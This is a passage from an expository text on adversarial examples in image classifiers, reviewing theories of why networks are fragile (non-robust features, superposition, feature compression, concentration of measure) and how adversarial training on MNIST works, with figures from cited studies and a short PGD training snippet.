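Ilyas and colleagues also tested whether shared non-robust features could explain transfer. They trained five network designs on the next-class images, which they had made with a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples more often fooled the designs that learned more from these images.

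### Objections to the wrong-label result

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, pointed out that a small change can also alter a robust feature slightly. Suppose a feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. Random labels make it useless. If the attack then raises it by 0.1 whenever the target is "cat" and lowers it by 0.1 whenever the target is "dog", it becomes weakly useful again, and a new network can learn it.

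To measure this leakage, Goh trained a linear classifier on the CIFAR-10 images using only ten provably robust features. With random targets, it reached 23.5% on the clean test set, so robust features explain at least part of the original result. Goh compares this figure with a total of 88%, but 88% matches the accuracy on the ImageNet groups, and the CIFAR-10 total is 63.3%. With the next class as target, the classifier reached only 6.81%, which is worse than guessing. In that version, the robust features still point to the original class because small changes can't reverse them. The 43.7% total with next-class targets is therefore better evidence for non-robust features than the 63.3% with random targets.

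Li and colleagues question whether non-robust features are useful in general. They trained networks on images rebuilt with a standard network, which should contain only non-robust features, and compared their accuracy with that of networks trained on the full images. On Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, supervised training kept 64.5% of the normal accuracy, but a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images, kept only 14.1%. With images rebuilt using a robust network, the figures were 88.0% and 86.1%. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that work for one kind of training. This is a good reason not to treat them as general knowledge about objects. But a standard digit classifier learns by supervised training, so these shortcuts can still make it vulnerable.

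### Adversarial examples that teach nothing useful

Nakkiran showed that adversarial examples can also exist without useful features. His attack uses the network it wants to fool, f, and ten other networks trained separately on the same data. At each step it tries to lower

L(f, x, t) + average of L(fᵢ, x, y) over the ten other networks

The first term makes f output the target t, while the second keeps the other networks on the true label y. Any pattern that also pushes the other networks towards t raises the second term, so the attack avoids it. Nakkiran then repeated the wrong-label experiment on CIFAR-10, always using the next class as the target. The budgets were 8/255 in the L∞ norm and 2.5 in the L2 norm, the latter five times the L2 budget of Ilyas and colleagues.

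| Attack used to make the training images | Transfer to a new network | Accuracy on true labels | Accuracy on shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L∞ | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's attack, L∞ | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, L2 | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's attack, L2 | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

His attack fooled f at least 98.6% of the time under both norms, but the examples fooled almost no other network. A new network trained on them learned only to match the visible shapes to the shifted labels. Under the L∞ norm, even a network trained on ordinary PGD examples followed the visible shapes more often than the hidden patterns, so the strength of the effect depends on the attack.

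Nakkiran also built a data set with no non-robust features in any reasonable sense. Its images are all black (−1) or all white (+1), with random noise of up to 0.1 in each pixel, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear classifier could withstand L∞ changes of up to 0.9. He trained a deep network on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including nearly all the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 then reversed its answer on almost every test image. The network had still been robust after a single pass through the data, so fitting the wrong labels had made it vulnerable.

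Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* that standard attacks exploit useful features, so fixing a network's bugs would not remove the weakness. They said they had never meant to claim that adversarial examples can't be bugs. They added that networks learn nothing useful from examples that don't transfer, as their explanation of transfer predicts. Nakkiran needed ten extra networks to avoid useful features, while ordinary PGD finds them without special effort. So both causes exist on CIFAR-10, and removing either one would leave some adversarial examples.

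### Evidence from digits

The closest experiment on MNIST used no adversarial changes. In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) trained a network on MNIST to 99.1% accuracy and used it to label the training images of Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes. The labels make no sense to a person, since a dress might be labelled "8". A new network trained only on these pictures and labels classified 91.04% of MNIST test digits correctly, or 94.5% when Wallace normalised the pictures with MNIST's mean and variance.

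Wallace concludes that the wrong-label experiment is a form of distillation, in which a new network is trained to copy an old one's outputs. Engstrom and colleagues reply that the copied features could not work on clean test images unless they were already useful. They also point to Nakkiran's examples, where the original network gave all of the same labels but a new network trained on them didn't recover what the original had learned. For MNIST, Wallace's result shows that a new network can learn a great deal about digits from unrelated pictures labeled by another network. It doesn't show whether the small changes that fool a digit classifier contain patterns from other digits.

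Tsipras and colleagues looked for non-robust features in MNIST more directly, using linear classifiers that separate 5s from 7s. An L∞ attack of size ε can lower a linear classifier's score by up to ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. A pixel is therefore likely to help a robust classifier only if its correlation with the label, the average of y · xᵢ, is at least ε in absolute value. The standard classifier gave weight even to pixels with very weak correlations. It classified 92.10% of clean test digits correctly but only 14.95% under attack at ε = 0.2. The adversarially trained classifier gave no weight to pixels with correlations below a threshold, and its ‖w‖₁ was 13.69, compared with 41.08 for the standard classifier. It classified 94.05% of training digits correctly without an attack and 76.05% with one. Its published test figures, 70.05% clean and 74.65% under attack,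 can't both be right, because an attacker can leave every digit unchanged, so accuracy can't be higher under attack.

They then trained ordinary classifiers on only the most strongly correlated pixels. Adding weaker pixels raised clean accuracy and lowered robustness, as the toy model predicts. However, some of the weak correlations may be accidental. In any finite set of digits, a pixel with no real connection to the label will show a small correlation by chance. Weights on such pixels would be a bug, and the experiment doesn't separate them from weights on pixels that are weak but useful.

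*How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) provides evidence for the bug explanation in a problem made from two MNIST images, a 0 and a 1. Each example is one of the two images with random noise added, and some of the training labels are wrong. The network's error stayed low, with and without an attack, when it could not fit the wrong labels. Fitting them raised its test error, and raised its error under attack even more. Few real MNIST labels are wrong, so this mechanism alone is unlikely to explain a classifier that fails on almost every digit.

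The toy model also predicts that robustness reduces accuracy, and on MNIST the drop is small. In another experiment by Tsipras and colleagues, a standard network scored 99.31% on clean digits. Adversarially trained networks scored 99.36% when trained for ε = 0.1 and 97.37% when trained for ε = 0.3. Ford and colleagues note that an MNIST model can resist small L∞ changes just by thresholding its input, for example by rounding each pixel to blank or full ink. A network therefore doesn't need non-robust features to classify digits accurately. If standard networks rely on them anyway, part of the reason must be the networks themselves or how people train them.

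### Features that share neurons

Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that the weakness comes from superposition inside the network. Superposition means that a layer represents more features than it has neurons. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of the layer's outputs, and a layer of 20 neurons can have only 20 directions at right angles to each other. If it represents 100 features, some of the directions must overlap, so activating one feature produces a faint false signal in others.

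On ordinary images, few features are active at once, so the false signals are small and the network can suppress them with a negative bias. But an attacker can slightly activate many features at once. Suppose 100 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1. Activating one of them by 0.05 adds only 0.005 to the target, but activating all of them by that amount adds 0.5, which may be more than the bias can suppress. As in the linear explanation, many small changes add up, but here the changes are to internal features instead of pixels.

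If this account is right, more superposition should make a network easier to fool, and making a network robust should reduce superposition. Gorton and Lewis tested both predictions in small networks that compress 100 numbers into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. When most of the inputs are zero, such a network learns to represent more features than it has hidden units. They varied the share of zeros across 30 networks and attacked each with changes whose L2 length was a tenth of the average input's. Vulnerability generally rose with superposition, though it dipped where features formed pairs that pointed in opposite directions. Adversarial training reduced superposition, and the features of the robust networks they compared overlapped about half as much.

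In ResNet-18, an image classifier, they could test only whether adversarial training affects superposition, because nobody has a method for changing superposition directly in a real network. To measure superposition indirectly, they trained sparse autoencoders, which try to rebuild a layer's outputs from a small number of features. The autoencoders made smaller errors on adversarially trained networks, which suggests less superposition. PGD examples activated 2.8 times as many of these features as clean images in the last group of layers, while FGSM examples activated about as many as clean images did.

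These results fit the superposition account, but the ResNet-18 tests can't distinguish it from the main alternative, which attributes the weakness to non-robust features. If adversarial training makes a network stop using those features, the network has fewer features to represent, and superposition should decrease for that reason alone. Superposition also can't explain every case. FGSM fools softmax regression on almost every digit, even though that model has no hidden layer in which features could share neurons.

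### Decisions based on a few compressed features

*Feature Compression May Be the Root Cause of Adversarial Fragility* (Gao, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a two-page AAAI paper, argues that a network is fragile because it uses only a small part of the difference between two classes. The researchers compare a network's worst case with that of an ideal classifier. They construct inputs x = Az, where z is a list of d values, each +1 or −1, and A is a d × d matrix of random numbers. The label is the last value in z.

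Changing only that last value moves x by twice the last column of A. With d = 784, the column is about √784 = 28 long, so the input moves by about 56. Gao and colleagues prove that the distance between the closest inputs from different classes grows in proportion to √d. A classifier that picks the nearest known example could therefore tolerate changes proportional to √d.

A linear network that outputs exactly the last value of z for every such input can't respond to movement along the other 783 columns of A, because its output must not depend on the other 783 values. It can respond to only one remaining direction, and the part of the last column that lies in this direction has a typical length of about 1. An attacker can reverse the answer by moving the input about that far in that direction alone. The network therefore tolerates only about 1/√d of the change that the best classifier could,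 or roughly 1/28 for 784 inputs.

The angle θ between the network's gradient and the straight line from one class to the other gives the same result. If the gradient has about the same length along the attack's route and the direct route, the attack needs about |cos θ| times the direct distance. For the tilted score u + 10v, cos θ is 1/√101, or about 0.1, which matches the shortening found earlier. Feature compression and boundary tilting therefore describe the same geometry. Tanay and Griffin attribute the tilt to overfitting, but here it occurs in a network that classifies every possible input correctly.

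The theory predicts |cos θ| in a trained network. Gao and colleagues trained ten linear networks with 12 inputs each. In nine of them, the measured value was within about 0.04 of the prediction. The tenth did not meet the theory's condition for an accurate prediction, and the two values were 0.78 and 0.07. Gao and colleagues report similar findings for nonlinear networks trained on MNIST and ImageNet. The 1/√d result depends on the random data and on a network that gives exactly the required outputs, so it doesn't establish a factor of 28 for real digits.

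In *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility*, a longer version of the work, Gao, Lu and colleagues (2024) use the account to criticise the theory of non-robust features. They argue that a so-called non-robust feature may be part of a robust one. Removing it from the training images would then be a mistake, because a robust classifier needs the whole feature.

### The bias of gradient descent

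Other researchers study which of the many possible networks training finds. Gao and colleagues summarise this work in their longer paper. In 2022 Vardi and colleagues proved that training can produce a fragile two-layer network on data that another network of the same general kind could classify robustly. Frei and colleagues extended the result to clustered data in 2023.

A linear example shows how training can give up distance. Suppose there are 100 training images, each of length 28 and all at right angles to each other. Gradient descent on a linear classifier tends towards the weights

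w = (y₁x₁ + y₂x₂ + … + y₁₀₀x₁₀₀)/784

which give every training image a score of exactly +1 or −1, as its label requires. These weights have a length of 10 × 28/784 = 0.36, so each image lies 1/0.36 = 2.8 from the boundary. But any two images are 28√2 = 39.6 apart, so a classifier that compared each new image with the nearest training image could tolerate a change of nearly 20. The linear classifier is fragile because all 100 images contribute to one score, and an attacker can use all 100 directions at once. No linear classifier can do better here. A network with hidden layers could, and the theorems concern cases where gradient descent fails to find such a network.

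This account predicts that a standard model will be fragile even when nothing in the data forces it to be. Its support comes from proofs about idealised data. The proof by Vardi and colleagues assumes that the training images are nearly at right angles to each other, which limits how many there can be, and the proof by Frei and colleagues assumes the same about the cluster centres. Raw MNIST digits are far from meeting this condition, because pixels can't be negative and the strokes of different digits often overlap.

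### Which explanations are compatible?

The weakness can come from both non-robust features in the data and a bias in training. Ilyas and colleagues themselves give a two-dimensional example in which a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists, but ordinary training learns a fragile one because it also uses a useful, non-robust feature. That feature is in the data, but the training method determines how much weight it gets. MNIST seems closer to this example than to the toy model of Tsipras and colleagues, since robust training reduces clean accuracy so little.

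Superposition is also compatible with non-robust features, because it concerns how a network stores features, not where they come from. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the wrong-label experiment works because adversarial changes activate mixtures of useful features, but they did not test this. They would also have to explain why networks of different designs can learn from the same mixtures.

The clearest conflict is between feature compression and the claim that the data are the main cause. In both explanations, a network may respond to a faint but predictive pattern. They differ on whether a robust classifier should ignore that pattern or combine it with the rest of the evidence.

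Superposition and compression could also both contribute to the weakness, even though the first involves storing too many features and the second using too few. A network could store many features in a hidden layer and still base each decision on a narrow combination of them. The robust linear classifier for 5s and 7s shows that the number of features is a poor test of compression. It used fewer pixels than the standard classifier, but they were the pixels in which the two digits differ most on average, so its weights probably pointed more directly from one class to the other.

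## Must every image classifier have this weakness?

Training can produce a fragile network even when a robust one exists. Some theorems show that if images are spread evenly enough through a space with hundreds of dimensions, almost every input lies close to one that the classifier gets wrong, however it was trained. Handwritten digits are spread far less evenly than these theorems assume, so the theorems do not rule out a robust digit classifier.

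### Concentration of measure

If a coin toss decides whether each pixel in a 784-pixel image is black or white, the number of black pixels averages 392, with a standard deviation of 14. Only about 1% of all possible images have 425 or more black pixels. If a classifier makes mistakes only on that 1%, an image with 392 black pixels is 33 changes away from a mistake, and about half of all images are at least that close. An attacker who can change 33 pixels, or 4% of the image, can therefore raise the error rate from 1% to about 50%.

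This example is the best case for the classifier because the mistakes all lie at one extreme. Mistakes arranged any other way would be closer to the remaining images. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2019) describes the general result that, for random black-and-white inputs, changing a number of pixels proportional to √n is enough to raise the error rate from 1% to 50%, wherever the errors are.

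The same thing happens on a sphere. On an ordinary sphere of radius 1, one hemisphere plus a strip reaching 0.1 past the equator covers 55% of the surface. In 784 dimensions it covers 99.7%. The squares of a point's 784 coordinates must add up to 1, so a typical coordinate is about 1/28, or 0.036, and nearly every point lies within 0.1 of the equator. A theorem called the isoperimetric inequality extends this to other shapes. Of all regions that cover half the sphere, a hemisphere gains the least area when it expands by a fixed distance, so any region that covers half of a high-dimensional sphere is close to almost every point on it. Mathematicians call this concentration of measure.

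### Two concentric spheres

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) applied this to an artificial problem in 500 dimensions. Each input is a random point on one of two concentric spheres, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to identify which sphere the point is on. The researchers trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points. It then classified 20 million new points without a mistake.

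They attacked it with a version of PGD that returns the point to the sphere after every step, so the true label can't change. The attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. By comparison, the two closest of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. In fewer than 100 dimensions, the same attack found no errors.

Gilmer and colleagues proved that errors this close are unavoidable unless the error rate is extremely small. If a classifier gets a share μ of the inner sphere wrong, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

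Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n

This is the earlier formula for a flat boundary in random noise, with noise of size 1/√n, but here it applies to every classifier, whatever the shape of its boundary. In 500 dimensions, it limits the distance to 0.10 for an error rate of 1% and to 0.21 for an error rate of one in a million. The researchers trained 60 networks of three designs, and the measured distances were all close to this limit.

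The theorem doesn't apply to a classifier that makes no errors, and one is easy to write down for this problem. A rule that compares the input's length with 1.15 is always right and withstands any change shorter than 0.15. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) also constructs a robust classifier for the two spheres.

Gilmer and colleagues showed how training can miss such a solution. They used a small network whose decision boundary is an ellipsoid, so that they could check each of its 500 axes separately. The network learned a perfect boundary from unlimited training data, but when it was trained on a million examples, at least 325 of the axes had the wrong length. Its estimated error rate was still no more than 10⁻¹¹. A random point has a small component along every axis, so the errors in length average out, but an attacker can move the point along the worst axes. In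 another run, they started training from a perfect boundary. The average loss kept falling, but adversarial examples appeared within 1,000 steps.

### A theorem that covers perfect classifiers

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a result that applies even to classifiers with no errors. They count any nearby image with a different predicted label as an adversarial example, even if its true label has changed too. They consider all images with n pixel values between 0 and 1, which form an n-dimensional cube. Each class has a probability density over the cube, and U is the highest value that the density reaches. A class spread evenly over the whole cube has U = 1, and a class packed into a small region has a large U. If the classifier assigns no more than half of the cube to a class, then a random image from that class is either misclassified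 or within an L2 distance ε of an image with another label, with probability at least

1 − U · exp(−πε²)/(2πε)

The published theorem has 2π in the exponent. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* corrects it to π, which is what the proof gives.

Suppose ten classes divide the cube equally and the images in each class are spread evenly over its part, so U = 10. At ε = 1, at least 93% of images are misclassified or have a neighbour within that distance with another label. At ε = 1.5, at least 99.9% are or do. The number of pixels doesn't appear in the formula, but two random images with 784 pixels lie about 11.4 apart, so a distance of 1 is small by comparison.

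The guarantee is much weaker for the L∞ norm. The theorem gives the same probability for an L∞ change of ε as for an L2 change of ε, even though an L∞ change of 0.3 has an L2 length of 8.4 if every pixel of a digit changes by the full 0.3. Shafahi and colleagues found sets for which this bound is nearly exact, so a better proof couldn't improve it much in general.

### Digits fill very little of the cube

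The value of U for real digits is unknown, but it must be enormous. If each pixel used only half of its range, independently of the others, the class would fill 1/2⁷⁸⁴ of the cube and U would be about 10²³⁶. The probability in the theorem would then stay below zero until ε reached about 13, which is more than the distance between two random images. Below that, the theorem would guarantee nothing. Real digits are even more restricted, because the corners are almost always blank and neighbouring pixels usually match.

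Gilmer and colleagues tested whether their theorem could hold on MNIST. They looked for a set that contains 1% of the digits but lies far from the rest, and found one by cutting pixel space with a flat boundary across the direction in which the digits vary most. The average distance from a digit to this set was 6.59. A set cut across a direction of low variance was much closer, at an average distance of 0.084, even though it contained only 0.01% of the digits. The error rate alone limits the distance on a sphere, where all directions are equivalent, but on MNIST the distance also depends heavily on where the errors are.

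Real networks show the same thing. The researchers' ordinary convolutional network had an error rate of 0.7%, and the nearest error they could find was 1.3 away on average. The network Mądry and colleagues had trained on adversarial examples had twice the error rate, 1.4%, but the average distance was about 5.0. The true distance is probably somewhat smaller, since an attack may miss the nearest error. Even so, digit classifiers can become much harder to fool without becoming more accurate. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, also concludes that the sphere result probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

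### Enlarged MNIST digits

To separate the effect of dimension from that of the data, Shafahi and colleagues enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a b × b block of identical pixels. A digit has 3,136 pixels when b = 2 and 12,544 when b = 4.

They proved that enlarging the digits doesn't change how robust the best possible classifier can be if the budget grows in proportion to b. A classifier for large digits can average each block and pass the result to a classifier for small ones. Averaging shrinks any change by a factor of at least b in the L2 norm, so a change of length bε to the large digit becomes a change of at most ε to the small one. Conversely, copying a change of length ε into the blocks produces a change of length bε.

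Standard networks didn't follow this rule and became much easier to fool as the images grew. Networks trained on adversarial examples did follow it: each doubling of the width also doubled the L2 change needed to fool them. Since the best possible robustness grew in proportion to the width, the standard networks' extra weakness must have come from training. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with enlarged photographs.

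Shafahi and colleagues also compared the 56 × 56 digits with CIFAR-10 photographs, which have a similar number of values (3,072). The CIFAR-10 networks were far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. The researchers attribute at least part of the gap to the photographs, which vary in more complicated ways and so fill more of the cube. They consider it ill-posed to ask whether adversarial examples are inevitable, because the answer depends on the data, the norm and the attacker's strength.

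### When can a robust classifier exist?

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, showed that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class fits almost entirely into a tiny volume. An image is safe from L2 changes of size ε only if it lies at least ε inside the region that the classifier assigns to its class. In high dimensions, nearly all of a region's volume is close to its surface. For example, if the region were a 784-dimensional ball of radius 1 and ε were 0.1, all the safe images would have to fit into about one part in 10³⁶ of its volume.

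Even if each class occupies a small volume, a robust classifier may not exist, because two classes could occupy the same small region. Pal and colleagues proved that one exists if the small regions of different classes are also more than 2ε apart, with a few exceptions. This classifier gives each region's label to everything within ε of that region. The result is consistent with that of Shafahi and colleagues, which guarantees nothing when a class is so concentrated. But the proof doesn't provide a general way to train a robust classifier.

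### How far apart are the digits?

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues measured the distances between classes on MNIST. Under the L∞ norm, the two closest training digits with different labels are 0.737 apart, and every test digit is at least 0.812 from any training digit with a different label. A classifier that chooses the class of the nearest training digit could therefore label every training digit correctly under changes of up to 0.368, half the smallest distance. For example, a training digit changed by 0.3 is still within 0.3 of its original and at least 0.437 from any training digit of another class. In contrast, Schott and colleagues fooled an ordinary network with a median L∞ change of 0.08.

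The gaps are also large in the L2 norm. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) reports a smallest distance of 3.03 between classes in a set of 10,000 MNIST images. Half of that is about 1.5, which is more than the median L2 change of 1.1 that Schott and colleagues needed to fool their network. Digits of different classes are therefore not so close together that standard models must have this weakness.

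Neural networks can represent the nearest-digit rule. *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (2021) proves that a two-layer network whose units compute L∞ distances can achieve 100% guaranteed robust accuracy on a data set with such gaps. The network needs one hidden unit per image, so it effectively stores the whole data set. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (2019) calculates the lowest error any classifier could achieve on the available images under L∞ attack. For MNIST, this minimum error is almost always zero until the budget reaches 0.5, when an attacker can make any two images identical.

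These results describe the images in the data set, and large L∞ distances between them are weak evidence that a classifier can also handle new images. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019) points out that the L∞ distance between two images is nearly always close to 1, because a single pixel that is inked in one and blank in the other is enough. Two 7s in different handwriting can be as far apart as a 7 and a 2, so the nearest training digit under this norm may have the wrong label even without an attack. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements don't prove that perfect robust accuracy is possible on all digits, but they still expect that a classifier can achieve both high accuracy and robustness on these test sets.

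Human vision is separate evidence that robust classification is possible. Pal and colleagues cite it as a classifier with good, though imperfect, robustness to small L2 changes, and people can usually still name a digit after FGSM has changed it by 0.3. However, human judgments also show that the classes are closer together than the gaps in MNIST suggest. Tramèr and colleagues' labellers read some altered images as a new digit, though each was at most 0.3 from a digit of another class. That is less than half the 0.737 gap that Yang and colleagues measured between classes in MNIST, which doesn't contain images like these.

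### Theorems about random networks

Shafahi and colleagues' theorem covers every classifier but only certain kinds of data. Other theorems cover almost any input, but only for networks with random weights. In these theorems, the input is fixed and the network has been initialised but not trained. The sign of the network's output determines which of two classes it chooses, so an adversarial example is a nearby input that reverses the sign. The network's new answer need not be wrong, because an untrained network's answers have nothing to do with the true labels.

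*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) proves that adversarial examples exist for random convolutional networks, including those with rectifiers and a fixed number of layers. Each position in the input has several values, called channels, such as the red, green and blue values of a colour pixel. The random weights are equally likely to point in any direction, so rotating the channel values in the same way at every position has the same effect as drawing new weights for the first layer.

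The proof is simplest for networks whose output changes sign when every input value does. Half of the rotated copies of an input then produce a positive output and half a negative one. By concentration of measure, almost every copy is close to another whose output has the opposite sign. With d channels, the distance between them is at most about 1/√d of the input's length, and less for many inputs. The proof doesn't show how to find the small change that flips the output.

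Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, proved a stronger result for a narrower group of networks. With probability at least 0.95, a single gradient step reverses the sign of the network's output, and the step's L2 length stays below a limit that doesn't grow with the number of input values, N. If most of those values are well away from zero, the input's length grows with √N, so the change is about 1/√N of that length, up to a constant factor. This is essentially the smallest change possible, as it is for a random linear score.

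Their argument is easiest to follow for an attack that moves continuously along the gradient. It has three parts:

- The network's output is probably no larger than some constant a.
- The gradient at the input probably has a length of at least C.
- Within a distance of 2a/C, the gradient probably changes by no more than C/3.

The slope is therefore at least 2C/3 along the whole path. Over a distance of 2a/C, the output falls by at least 4a/3, which is more than a, so it changes sign.

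Neither theorem covers a typical MNIST network, even before training. A grey digit has only one channel, so there is nothing to rotate in Daniely's proof. Daniely and Mehalel require many input channels, limited growth in the number of channels from one layer to the next, and a smooth activation function, which excludes the ordinary rectifier. Inkawhich's network goes from 1 channel to 32 and then 64, and uses rectifiers. Most of a digit's pixels are blank, so the length of its pixel vector is smaller than assumed in the comparison with √N.

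Neither theorem applies to trained networks. In experiments by Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, training seemed to leave large gradients in place away from the training images, so some of a random network's weakness might survive training, but the proofs don't establish that.

### Does higher resolution make images easier to attack?

*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) tests the effect of dimension on real colour images. The researchers used images of vegetable seeds and food, along with pictures made by ten image generators, and reduced each image to widths of 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels. They trained 192 networks across four designs, each with no defence or one of three defences. For each network, they measured the mean squared change per pixel value enough to fool it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly.

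The table shows the most robust network at each size, with the mean squared change in millionths. The last two columns give these figures as L2 lengths.

| Images | Mean squared change, width 64 | Mean squared change, width 400 | L2 length, width 64 | L2 length, width 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetable seeds | 667 | 43.2 | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food | 316 | 56.8 | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| Generated pictures | 71.1 | 3.08 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

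The mean squared change per pixel value fell by a factor of between 6 and 23, so high-resolution images can be attacked with fainter changes. But the total L2 length rose in all three cases. The measured drops lie between two predictions. If the same L2 length had worked at both sizes, as Shafahi and colleagues' formula suggests for evenly spread classes, the mean squared change would have fallen by a factor of 39, because the larger images have 39 times as many values. If the images had behaved like enlarged digits under the best possible classifier, it would not have fallen at all.

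The study also checked how much of the cube each class fills. The researchers drew the smallest box around each class, aligned with the directions in which its images vary, and calculated λ, defined by

volume of the box = exp(−λn)

where n is the number of values in an image. For the vegetable seeds, the average λ rose from 0.80 at a width of 32 pixels to 2.91 at a width of 96. The share of the cube that a class fills therefore shrinks at least exponentially as images grow, and Shafahi and colleagues' theorem guarantees nothing for changes as small as those in the table. The researchers had to rotate, crop and filter their images to get enough of them for this calculation, so the exact values of λ are uncertain.

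### Exponential misalignment

Another 2026 study, *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, measures the regions that networks assign to each class instead of the regions that real images occupy. It considers all inputs to which a network gives one class a probability above 90%. To sample them, the researchers started from random noise and followed the gradient until the network's confidence passed that threshold. They then calculated the participation ratio, which estimates how many dimensions the samples fill:

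(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_D²)

Here λᵢ is the variance of the samples along the i-th of D perpendicular directions. The ratio is D if the variance is equal in all directions and 1 if all the variance is in one direction.

For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for real photographs of a class. For a standard ImageNet network with a threshold of 80%, it was over 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs. The researchers call this gap exponential misalignment, because the volume of a region typically grows exponentially with its dimension. They argue that a class region that extends in nearly every direction must pass close to almost any image.

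Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, the more robust ones had lower ratios, but even the most robust had a ratio of about 250, far above that of real photographs. The researchers also calculated distances for a simplified class region shaped like an ellipsoid. As its dimension rose to the full 3,072, its average squared distance from a random point fell from about 500 to about 50.

The correlation doesn't show that high dimension causes the weakness. The sampling method may create part of the correlation, because random noise already varies in every direction. If a network is easy to fool, the search changes the noise very little, and the samples keep nearly all of the noise's dimensions. A high ratio may be another sign that the class region is close by, rather than a separate reason for it. In a test of CLIP, a network that matches images to text, a string of meaningless letters produced about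 as many dimensions as the description of a real scene.

### Which claims hold for 784-pixel digits?

Concentration of measure occurs in the 784-dimensional cube, but no theorem here uses it to prove that every digit classifier must be fragile. Digit images are too concentrated for Shafahi and colleagues' bound to show this, and Gilmer and colleagues' figure of 6.59 rules out a close equivalent of the sphere theorem on MNIST.

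The results on class separation apply to digits. They show that a classifier can protect the known digits against L∞ changes of up to 0.368, but not that the same classifier can also read unfamiliar handwriting. The resolution study and the misalignment study did not test digits. Nguyen and colleagues found that a standard digit classifier confidently classifies images resembling television static as digits, so its class regions probably also extend far beyond real digits. None of these studies measured the dimension of those regions.

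Two classifiers can differ greatly in how well they withstand the same attack. Yang and colleagues trained two convolutional networks of different sizes on MNIST with standard training. The smaller one classified 99.20% of clean test digits correctly and the larger one 99.51%. Under a 10-step PGD attack at ε = 0.1, accuracy fell to 59.83% for the smaller network and 86.01% for the larger one. Both networks learned from the same 784-pixel images, so neither the data nor the number of pixels can explain the difference.

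## Can a digit classifier be made resistant?

A digit classifier becomes much harder to fool if it trains on attacked images instead of clean ones. One network trained this way on MNIST kept 89.3% accuracy under the strongest attack its developers tried at ε = 0.3. With ordinary training, the same design fell to 6.4% under FGSM alone. The protection is narrower than it may appear from that result. Several other defences worked only because they disabled the attacks used to test them.

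### Training on the worst case

Instead of minimising the average loss on the images as they are, adversarial training looks for weights θ that give a low average loss on the worst permitted version of each image. Mądry and colleagues write this as a min-max problem:

minimise over θ the average of ( maximum over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) )

The attack searches for the inner maximum, and training performs the outer minimization by adjusting the network to reduce that maximum. If the inner maximum is small for an image, no permitted change can fool the network on that image, regardless of the attack used.

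Each training step solves the inner problem approximately and then updates the weights once:

```python
x_adv = pgd(model, x, y, eps=0.3, alpha=0.01, steps=40)
optimizer.zero_grad()
loss = F.cross_entropy(model(x_adv), y)
loss.backward()
optimizer.step()
```

The function `pgd` runs the attack with the weights fixed. The remaining lines are an ordinary training step on the attacked images, using the true labels. The code attacks the original digits again each time it reuses them, because the weights have changed.

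The four-pixel classifier from the FGSM example can show one step by hand. Its score was s = 3x₁ − 2x₂ + x₃ − x₄, and an attack with ε = 0.2 lowered the score of a 7 from 0.9 to −0.2. The score is linear, so this attack is exactly the worst case. The attacked image has a 45% probability of being a "7", which makes the derivative of the loss with respect to each weight −0.55 times the attacked pixel. With a learning rate of 0.4, the weights change as follows:

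| Pixel | Original value | Attacked value | Old weight | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.8 | 0.6 | 3 | 3.13 |
| x₂ | 0.3 | 0.5 | −2 | −1.89 |
| x₃ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| x₄ | 0.9 | 1.0 | −1 | −0.78 |

The attacked image now scores 0.15. No weight changed sign, so this image is still the worst case, and the classifier now withstands every change of up to 0.2 to this digit. An ordinary training step on the original image, with the same learning rate, would have left the attacked image's score at −0.02.

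For a linear classifier that separates two classes, an attack without clipping lowers every margin by ε‖w‖₁, so adversarial training computes the loss after subtracting that amount. Goodfellow and colleagues compare this with an ordinary penalty on large weights. The adversarial term fades once the classifier separates the digits by a wide enough margin, while a weight penalty keeps pushing the weights toward zero.

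The code treats the attacked image as fixed when it updates the weights, although different weights would have a different worst case. Danskin's theorem justifies this, because it implies that the derivative of the worst-case loss with respect to the weights equals the derivative of the loss at the worst-case image. Its conditions don't strictly hold here, because rectifiers and max pooling make the loss non-smooth and PGD finds only approximate maxima. Mądry and colleagues nevertheless saw the loss on attacked digits fall steadily during training.

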